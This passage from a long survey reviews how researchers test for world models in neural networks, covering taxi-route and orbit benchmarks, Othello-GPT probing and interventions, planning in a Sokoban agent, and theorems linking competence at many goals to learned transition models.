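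Other researchers have questioned what the mirror test measures. People may compensate by deliberately aiming elsewhere, which makes implicit adaptation hard to isolate. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* suggests that people may also suppress implicit adaptation because the errors under a mirror keep changing direction. *Implicit processes do not contribute to learning to reach* (Heirani Moghaddam, Cressman and Manson, 2026) gave 42 people either a 20° rotation or a mirror reversal of similar size, and concluded that implicit processes did not help people learn the small reversal. If people do suppress implicit adaptation, the way it changes over many trials is a less reliable guide to how it works.

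People can eventually learn to move with mirrored vision, but perhaps not through implicit adaptation. In *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control*, people tracked a moving target with a rotated or mirrored cursor. When the cursor returned to normal, those who had practised with the rotation still moved about 25° off course. Those who had practised with the mirror showed no such aftereffect, which suggests that they had built a new controller and left the old one unchanged. This result fits the view that implicit adaptation can't cope with a reversal, but it does not settle whether implicit adaptation uses a forward model when the cursor is only rotated.

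A third position lies between the two accounts. According to *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives*, the brain can learn which way an error changes when a command changes, and use this to correct the controller. After training with reversed feedback, people often adjusted a reach in the right direction when the target jumped. The controller would still learn directly from errors, but it would use a small part of what a forward model contains, the sign of the relationship between command and error.

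More recent evidence for forward models comes from reaches that people prepare but do not make. In these experiments, people saw a cursor error after withholding the movement, and their next reach still shifted to compensate. The experimenters concluded that the brain predicts the sensory result of a plan even if the arm stays still. A policy that learns only from completed movements has trouble explaining this result, but one that learns from the gap between cursor and target might explain it, if planning a reach is enough to make that policy open to correction.

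## Behavioural tests of world models in AI systems

Researchers often look for world models in transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, which learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. The simplest test of whether a transformer has learned how some world works is whether each step it predicts is possible in that world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can pass this test with almost no information about the world.

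### Legal moves without a map

Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full one. On a board 1,000 rows high, its picks are legal in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of where the discs are.

A network can predict legal next moves with near-perfect accuracy and still have a very inaccurate model of the game. If it always allowed every legal move and no others, it would have captured the whole game, since a legal game is just a series of legal moves.

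Vafa and colleagues therefore look further ahead. They use the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about machines with a finite number of states, like Moore's sealed machines. It implies that any two different states of the smallest such machine allow different sets of sequences. A network that has learned the machine should therefore meet two conditions:

- After two sequences that lead to the same state, it allows the same continuations.
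- After two sequences that lead to different states, it allows different continuations.

In a hypothetical town, four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie in a row from west to east. A taxi can only go east from A and only west from D, but it can go either way from B or C. From A, the routes "east" and "east, east, west" both lead to B, so a neural network should allow the same continuations after either. The route "east, east" leads to C. B and C have the same legal next moves, so checking the next move can't show whether the network distinguishes them. Checking two moves ahead can, because a taxi can go east twice from B but only once from C.

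A network can meet one condition and fail the other. A network that allows east and west everywhere treats all routes to B alike but doesn't distinguish B from C. A network that counts moves east and ignores moves west distinguishes "east" from "east, east", but after "east, east, west" it places the taxi at C instead of B. It therefore rejects "east, east" as the next two moves, though it would allow them after the shorter route to B.

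Vafa and colleagues turn these conditions into scores. Compression is the share of pairs of routes to the same state that the network treats alike. Distinction recall compares two different states. It takes the continuations that are valid from the first state but not the second, and measures the share that the network also allows only from the first. A network rarely gives any move a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%.

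In principle, the same conditions apply to a video generator. Suppose a ball rolls behind a red box in one clip and behind a blue box in another, and both clips end with the same view of the two boxes. Lifting the red box should reveal a ball only in the first clip. A generator that loses track of hidden state, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory team warned, would not tell these situations apart. But scoring a video generator this way is harder than scoring a taxi route, because someone has to decide when two generated futures count as the same.

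### A taxi network in Manhattan

To apply the tests, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. They trained networks on taxi directions, each giving a starting point, a destination and a list of compass moves. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks.

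The networks seemed to know the city well. Given new pairs of places, they produced valid routes 96–99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases. Nearly all their next moves were legal. The other tests gave a different picture:

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
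|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The detour test replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones, and the network had to find its way from there. When the replacements were instead the legal moves to which the network gave the lowest probability, the random-walk network's success rate at the 75% replacement level fell to 51%, whereas a driver with a map could have rerouted every time.

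The networks trained on shortest routes may have low distinction scores partly because of what they learned to imitate. In the four-junction town, a taxi at B that is bound for C should go east once and stop. A network trained only on shortest routes would give "east, east" almost no probability from either B or C, even if it had a perfect map, so it would seem unable to tell the two junctions apart. This objection applies less to the compression score, because both routes in each pair end at the same intersection and have the same destination.

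Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when real streets could not account for a route. The resulting map had streets that pointed in impossible directions or needed flyovers above other streets. As a control, they took valid routes, introduced random errors at the same rate as the network's, and got a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

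They found similar gaps with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed where three people sat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further clues after both sets in only 21% of cases.

### A good map and a lost driver

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a faithful map of Manhattan inside the random-walk network. From the network's internal activity, they could usually identify the current intersection and, for 89% of the legal moves they tested, the intersection that the move led to. When they edited the activity to encode a different intersection next to the destination, the network usually made the move that would reach the destination from there, which shows that it was using the map.

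The network errs because it sometimes loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network makes a move that would be legal there. That move is often legal at the true position too, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns, so a test of legal next moves would miss many of these errors.

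The lapses mostly happened when the taxi had made many moves and was still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. Training rides typically started nine moves from the destination, whereas half the pairs of places used to draw the map were at least 32 moves apart. Vafa and colleagues' control rules out random slips as the cause of the strange map, but not errors caused by the network tracking the taxi's position incorrectly.

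The same problem affected the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair reaching the same intersection. The network encoded that intersection correctly in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score therefore measured how hard the rest of the ride was, not whether the network represented both routes as reaching the same place.

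To test their explanation, they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and success in the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but the network still failed that test 28% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues were right that the network's routes do not fit the streets of Manhattan, and the network should not be relied on alone for long journeys. But those routes did not show that it lacked an internal map. Their conclusion that there was no such map is better supported for the network trained on shortest routes. In a network trained that way, Beckmann and colleagues could identify where a move led only 24% of the time.

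Others have tried to fix the networks by changing how they are trained. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item. A standard transformer can look back at the whole sequence at every step, so it has little need to summarise the past. If the extra predictions were perfect, each internal state would have to contain everything in the past that helps to predict the future.

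Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in small networks that learned from random walks. It improved the networks' internal maps more than their navigation. The share of moves whose result could be identified rose from 82% to 95%, but compression rose only from 0.52 to 0.56 and detour success only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training networks to predict several moves at once, and further adjusting their internal states, improved their compression and detour scores. However, its detour test replaced only 1% of moves, which is much easier than replacing 75%. So far, the choice of training routes has made a bigger difference than either change.

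### Orbits without forces

Someone with a good model of a world should be able to use it to answer questions they have not practised. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained them by gravity, which also explains much besides orbits.

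Newton's method can predict an orbit in small steps. If r is the planet's distance from the sun, G the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and Δt the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × present position − previous position − (GM/r³) × present position × Δt².

In units where GM = 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a time of 0.2. Newton's formula predicts that after another 0.2 the planet will be at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Someone following Kepler could instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Both methods predict the orbit, but only Newton's computes the sun's pull as an intermediate step.

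Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small sample of the forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The true force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, and three of the formulas did not contain the distance.

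Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, but the orbit of a light planet hardly depends on that mass. A network given only positions may therefore be unable to work out the force on a planet in an unfamiliar solar system, even if it has learned Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a method that recovered the correct law, but that method was given the masses. The objection is weaker for our own solar system, where the network could have learned from the sample of forces how to scale its answer for each planet. The objection also doesn't explain why distance disappeared.

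They also developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. They train a network on many small, invented tasks whose answers depend only on the state of the world, and see how it generalises. If the network has learned to use those states, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same state, and often different answers when the states differ. These are the Myhill–Nerode conditions again, applied to what the network learns from the new tasks.

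Vafa and colleagues gave invented tasks based on the board game Othello to two transformers, one already trained to predict games and one untrained. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, and the untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained one scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next.

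This probe comes closer than the taxi tests to detecting an explicit model, meaning one that a system can reuse. A network that fails it could still have a model that works well for the original task, if further training does not draw on that model. Such a network could not be relied on to apply its model to new problems.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the failure on orbits came from the way positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label. The network started with no information about which labels stood for neighbouring places, and even after training it had learned their order only roughly. An inaccurate map of space makes it hard to compute distances and even harder to compute forces.

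Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. A network that could use up to 100 encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly in its internal activity, and the force less well. A network that could use only two, all that Newton's method needs, encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The network with more positions predicted orbits more accurately, so accuracy would have been a poor way to tell which one had found Newton's law.

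A network that fails to transfer to forces may therefore still have a good model of orbits, but a different one from the model the experimenter was looking for. It is less clear whether Vafa and colleagues' network had such a model, because Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits with a single planet, relied on reading quantities from inside their networks, and did not repeat the transfer test. One could test the behaviour of Liu and colleagues' networks by giving the planet a sudden push in mid-orbit. A network that computes the force from recent positions should predict accurately again after two new observations, while one that fits an ellipse to a long history should take longer, because that history still includes positions from the old orbit.

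### Exploring first and answering later

The taxi and planet networks learned from data that someone else had chosen. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, in which a person or AI system has to collect the evidence. The participant first explores an unfamiliar world with no score, reward or time limit, and can reset the world to its starting point. The participant then faces an altered version of the world, or a new goal in it.

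Their benchmark, AutumnBench, contains 43 small worlds drawn on grids. Some resemble arcade games and others simulate things such as growing plants. Each has three tasks:

- predict the hidden part of a final scene by choosing from six options
- notice when one of the world's rules changes
- reach a given arrangement of the grid.

An agent that had only memorised rewarding moves would have nothing to guide its choices, because exploration brings no reward. The rule change serves a similar purpose to the closed door in the robots' maze.

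People scored 90.2%, while OpenAI's o3, the best of the five AI models in the main experiment, scored 27.5%. Warrier and colleagues later tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall. It scored 55.8% on reaching goals and 44.2% on hidden scenes, but only 19.8% on noticing changes.

The human score overstates how well a typical person did. Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores to reduce the effect of people who were not trying. A problem could therefore count as fully solved even if only a quarter of the people solved it. Each AI model had one attempt. The models also read the grid as lists of colour names, while people watched it move, so some of the models' errors may have come from misreading the grid.

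When exploring, people often reset the world and repeated nearly the same actions, as one would to find out what a single change does. The models reset much less often and repeated themselves less when they did. But poor exploration can't fully explain the gap in scores. While exploring, o3 triggered 78% of the rules in an average world, compared with 92.5% for people, a much smaller difference than the one in their scores. Warrier and colleagues found that models often kept to a rule they had inferred even after noticing evidence against it.

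A low score on AutumnBench can mean that a system explored badly, failed to learn the rules, held on to a wrong rule, or learned the rules but planned badly. A high score is more informative, because a system must avoid all these failures to get one.

### One model, two scores

A system's score also depends on what it can remember between moves. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for the same AI model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

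The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations to make room. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning, while its best score in the Standard harness came at the highest reasoning setting.

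OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still much higher than Sol.

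Each score therefore measures the model and its harness together. A model that works out a rule but loses its reasoning before the next move can look as if it never found the rule. The models tested on AutumnBench may have had this problem too. Warrier and colleagues gave them the full record of their actions and observations, but not their reasoning from earlier turns. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much this lowered them.

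The harness can also hold the world model. In another setup, Astra could write and run programs while playing. In a maze game with moving guards, it wrote one program to model the guards' patrols and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of Astra and its tools, since the people ARC Prize tested had no such help. The patrol program is an explicit model, whatever Astra's network contains, and an engineer could run it to predict where the guards will go next.

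## Looking for models inside trained networks

An engineer can read the program that Astra wrote to predict the guards' patrols. A trained network is much harder to read, because it consists of millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Researchers who look for a model inside one usually start with a probe and then try an intervention.

A probe is a small classifier that takes the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input, and predicts some fact about the world, such as which junction a taxi has reached. A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights on examples whose answers they know and test the probe on new ones.

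A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A car engine's temperature contains information about how long the car has been running, but the car doesn't use it to keep time. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene: they alter the activations until the probe decodes a different fact, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its output fits the new fact. Beckmann and colleagues did this when they edited the taxi network's encoded position.

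### A board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules.

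On new games, the trained network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" mislabelled at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% on a randomised network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the randomised network.

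Li and colleagues then changed one square at a time, adjusting the activations until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. Later layers could restore the original disc, so the researchers repeated the adjustment layer by layer. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06.

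This is good evidence that the network uses an encoded board to find legal moves, because no stored game could contain an unreachable board. In the terms used earlier, it supports the claim that the network has an implicit model of the present state. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board.

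### What a probe can add

The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could itself work out the board from activations that only preserve the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes. Those probes failed on a randomised network, which partly answers the concern.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe can read the Othello board from the network's activations if it labels discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose one activation is +1 for that player's disc and −1 for the opponent's. Then +1 means black on Black's turn and white on White's turn. To get the colour, a probe would have to multiply this activation by another that records whose turn it is,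 and a linear probe can only add. The nonlinear probe used earlier had probably done this conversion, but the network itself had computed the state of the board.

Even a linear probe's score can be misleading if simpler information predicts most of the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each score with a floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from simple features of the input without using the network. The result is

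share of the gap closed = (probe accuracy − floor)/(1 − floor).

For Othello, the features included who had placed a disc on each square but left out all later changes of colour. They gave a floor of 80% accuracy when discs were labelled "black" and "white". With these labels, a linear probe scored 74%, below the floor, and a nonlinear probe scored 89%, closing 45% of the gap between the floor and 100%. When discs were labelled "mine" and "yours", a linear probe scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. The network therefore encodes the changes of colour, which are the hard part of tracking the board.

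Richens and colleagues warn that requiring sensible behaviour after an intervention already assumes a causal model. To decide which moves are sensible on an impossible board, someone has to change one square and hold everything else fixed, and only a causal model can determine what should follow. A network could predict every board that occurs in play and still respond erratically to one that can't occur. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a network has no world model, though this is no reason to discount Othello-GPT's success.

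### Many local rules

The network might compute the board with a compact procedure that applies the rules of Othello, or with a large collection of special cases. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, found evidence for special cases. One rule they identified was roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who moved". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

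They also found 610 units that each detected, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and units in three of the later layers covered about 75% of them. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, as expected if many rules contribute to each prediction. Other units responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in a game. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside these rules.

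Readers replied that a fast parallel computation would look like this anyway. A short program that checks every square for legal moves becomes many local checks when it runs, and if they all happen at once, an observer may not recognise the program. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers, while the obvious way to reconstruct a board applies up to 60 moves one after another. It can't build each board from the finished version of the last one, because that version is ready only after the layers that would need it have run.

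These replies show that local rules are compatible with an implicit model. But how the network computes the board still matters for predicting its behaviour. A compact procedure should work on any board, whereas a collection of local rules may fail in rare positions that the rules don't cover.

### From the present board to the next

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that being able to decode a board from a network is weak evidence that the network has captured how boards change. They cite Vafa and colleagues' finding that an Othello-GPT trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. The network also produced mostly invalid games when even a few of its moves were replaced with other legal ones. Cao and colleagues infer that near-perfect decoding can coexist with memorised statistics.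 However, decoding was not near-perfect for the championship-trained network. In Li and colleagues' version, their best probe mislabelled 9.4% of squares, and the network made illegal predictions about 5% of the time.

Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and found that linear probes on the original network separated them from legal ones. They also measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next. A score based on this distance ranked a random illegal move as more suspicious than a random legal one about 68% of the time. They leave causal tests to future work. Even a perfect detector would not show that the network predicts transitions, because whether a move is legal depends only on the present board.

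*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues could also decode which discs were changing colour at each turn. An engineer could add a hypothetical move to the list of moves and read the resulting board with a probe, so the network and probe together would work as a forward model. But the network only has to output which moves are legal now, so it doesn't need to look ahead in this way itself.

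### Plans in a box-pushing game

Looking ahead is more useful in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily push one into a corner where it gets stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play on an 8×8 grid with four boxes, without being given a model of the game. Its network runs the same computation three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

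For every square, Bush and colleagues decoded the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each linear probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. Probes given the puzzle itself instead of the activations did much worse, so the answers were not obvious from the layout.

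The decoded answers, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and often several grew at once. Sometimes a longer route replaced a short one that was blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plan came to match its later behaviour more closely. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

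To test whether the plans guided behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the activation pattern for "never" to squares on that route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, with the range across the network's three layers:

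| Route changed | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is strong evidence that the network encodes a plan and acts on it. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, since it consists mainly of examples in which a better route replaced a poor one. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, however it predicts them, and acts on them.

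The probes decode what will happen given what the agent is going to do, much as a successor representation does, but not the result of an arbitrary push. Still, a stored table of future visits would not improve while the agent stood still, so the network must be computing something about the consequences of its moves. The study therefore supports the view that the agent plans with an implicit model. To support an explicit one, researchers would need to find a part of the network that predicts the result of any push and that the agent can reuse for other goals.

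### Probing language models

The text that a language model reads is often enough to predict what a probe is trained to detect. Garg re-examined probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier given only the words of the conversation was 92–98% accurate. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores don't show whether the network had a model of the user.

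In a harder test, researchers trained probes to detect whether statements about which of two numbers is larger were true. The probes then classified statements about Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a classifier trained on the wording alone did no better than chance. This is evidence of a general representation of truth, but the statements were about fixed facts, not about how a situation would change.

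*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) looked for information about causes in the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters gave the model a record of controlled interventions and asked whether an action directly affected a particular target, or with what delay. A linear probe could recover much of the answer from the activations. But when they prompted the same model to reason causally as it chose actions in a complex environment, only about 11% of the targets it identified were correct. The environment contained noise and hidden variables, so the gap may partly reflect a harder task. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will act on a cause just because a probe can decode it. Zhu similarly warns that ordinary language training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long periods.

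### Tables of shallow circuits

A LessWrong post from March 2026, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, proposes that language models work without much planning. Its author had expected systems this capable to pursue goals ruthlessly, but thinks that current ones mostly don't. The post suggests that a model contains a vast number of short computations, or circuits, and that a simple process selects which to use. Each circuit can pass its output to others and correct some of their errors.

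Part of the argument is that one pass through GPT-3 takes a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question is. The network multiplies matrices 12,288 numbers wide. A computer that adds 12,288 numbers in pairs, doing all the pairs at once, needs 14 rounds, so each multiplication takes about 14 steps in sequence. The author also observes that language models often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to devise a new one.

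If this is right, safety training might be able to find and remove harmful circuits one by one. The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion of them.

Several readers accepted much of the post's description but not its conclusions. One pointed out that simple logic gates are shallow too, yet engineers can combine them into any program. Others replied that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics. The post treats each word a model writes as a bottleneck that carries only about ten bits to the next step, but readers objected that later steps can also use internal activations from earlier ones.

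The post reports no experiments, and its observations about strategies are informal. Othello-GPT is shallow and seems to use many local rules, but it still encodes the board, so shallow circuits don't rule out an implicit model. They make a long search within a single pass less likely. The Sokoban agent gets around this limit by repeating its computation, and a language model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning. The author concedes that long chains of reasoning complicate the argument.

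*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) offers a version that researchers could test from behaviour alone. On this theory, a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, should therefore predict success better for language models than for people. Chess with slightly altered rules would be one test. This is an as-if claim, because it describes performance but not what is inside the network. Researchers would have to define "sufficiently similar" before testing it. Otherwise, someone could reconcile the theory with Othello-GPT's success on games with an opening it had never seen by saying that those games were similar enough to its training games.

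## Whether competence at many goals requires a world model

Probes and interventions can show what one network contains, but researchers have to repeat the work for each new network. A more general approach is to prove that any agent good enough at some class of tasks must contain a model of its world. An observer could then infer from competence alone that an agent has such a model.

### A regulator that never moves

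The best-known attempt to show that good control requires a model is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They define a good regulator as one that makes an outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a room gets one unit of daylight in sunny weather and none in cloudy weather, and a lamp can add one unit. A regulator that switches the lamp on only when it is cloudy keeps the room at exactly one unit. If it sometimes chose at random, the brightness would vary. The best regulator therefore has a fixed response to each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby count this fixed mapping as a model of the weather.

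Richens and colleagues object that the theorem establishes only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which could be the same action in every situation. If the room had a thick blind instead of a lamp, keeping the blind closed would make the room equally dark in all weathers. This regulator would be perfect by the theorem's standard, but nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. (The internal model principle needs an extra condition to exclude a similar case.) Even the lamp is only matched to the present weather and doesn't predict what the weather will be.

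Later theorems assume a more demanding kind of competence. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts, which are changes in how the world produces what the agent observes, must have learned a causal model of its environment. Suppose a barometer's needle always falls when a storm arrives. In ordinary conditions, an agent can rely on the needle without knowing whether the needle causes the storm, but to keep doing well after somebody jams the needle, the agent needs to know that the needle doesn't cause the storm.

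### Goals as sequences and alternatives

The theorem in *General agents contain world models* concerns one environment and many goals. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent always observes the current state, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. They also assume that some series of actions can lead from any state to any other. This excludes irreversible events, such as breaking a vase, which often matter most for safety.

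A simple goal is a set of desired situations to be reached now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", and a goal can include several alternative sequences. A goal's depth is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, it has to compare the chance that the repair works with the chance of finding an engineer.

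The agent's policy takes a goal and the history so far, and gives an action. Richens and colleagues define competence as a limit δ on the agent's regret, which means that for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. They assume nothing about how the agent was built or trained, or whether its beliefs are consistent.

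They prove that an observer can then estimate every transition probability p from the policy alone, with an error of at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent. The guarantee tightens as the agent gets better or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 would reveal an accurate model if its competence extended to deep enough goals.

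### Reading a probability from a first move

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot's world includes a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to recover that figure. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- step left first, then push the door n times and have it open at most k times
- step right first, then push the door n times and have it open more than k times.

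The robot has to commit itself with its first step. After each push, it returns to the same spot for the next try. There is no time limit and every state is reachable, so a suitable policy gets back with probability 1, and the journeys don't reduce the chance of success. The number of openings, X, then follows the binomial distribution. With ten tries:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k |
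|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

With 10 tries, an optimal robot steps right when k is 6 or less and left when k is 7 or more. It switches at 7 only if p is between about 0.645 and 0.741. Richens and colleagues' algorithm estimates p as (k − ½)/n, where k is the value at which the robot switches and n is the number of tries, so the estimate here is 0.65. With 100 tries, the robot switches at k = 70, so p must be between about 0.694 and 0.704, and the estimate is 0.695. The observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and result.

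An imperfect robot's choices are less informative. If δ is 0.5, it may pick the worse alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. With ten tries, it could first step left at k = 6, 7 or 8. With 100 tries, it could do so at any k from 68 to 72, which is a much narrower range as a share of the tries.

The paper uses n for depth in the theorem and for the number of tries in the proof. Each try consists of two simple goals (reach the door and push it, then get the specified result), and the first step adds one, so ten tries have a depth of 21. For p = 0.7 and a perfect agent, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 at that depth, and at most 0.046 at a depth of 201 (100 tries).

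The procedure can miss rare events. If something happens on fewer than about 6.7% of tries, it probably won't happen in ten tries, so an optimal agent always prefers "at most k", even when k is zero. The observer then can't distinguish the event from an impossible one. With 100 tries, the limit falls to about 0.7%. Richens and colleagues note that a limited agent need not have learned unlikely transitions. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to extract a model to foresee accidents.

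### A test on agents that had models

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each length. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps of experience | Maximum goal depth 10 | Maximum goal depth 50 | Maximum goal depth 600 |
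|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The procedure still worked because their average regret was low enough.

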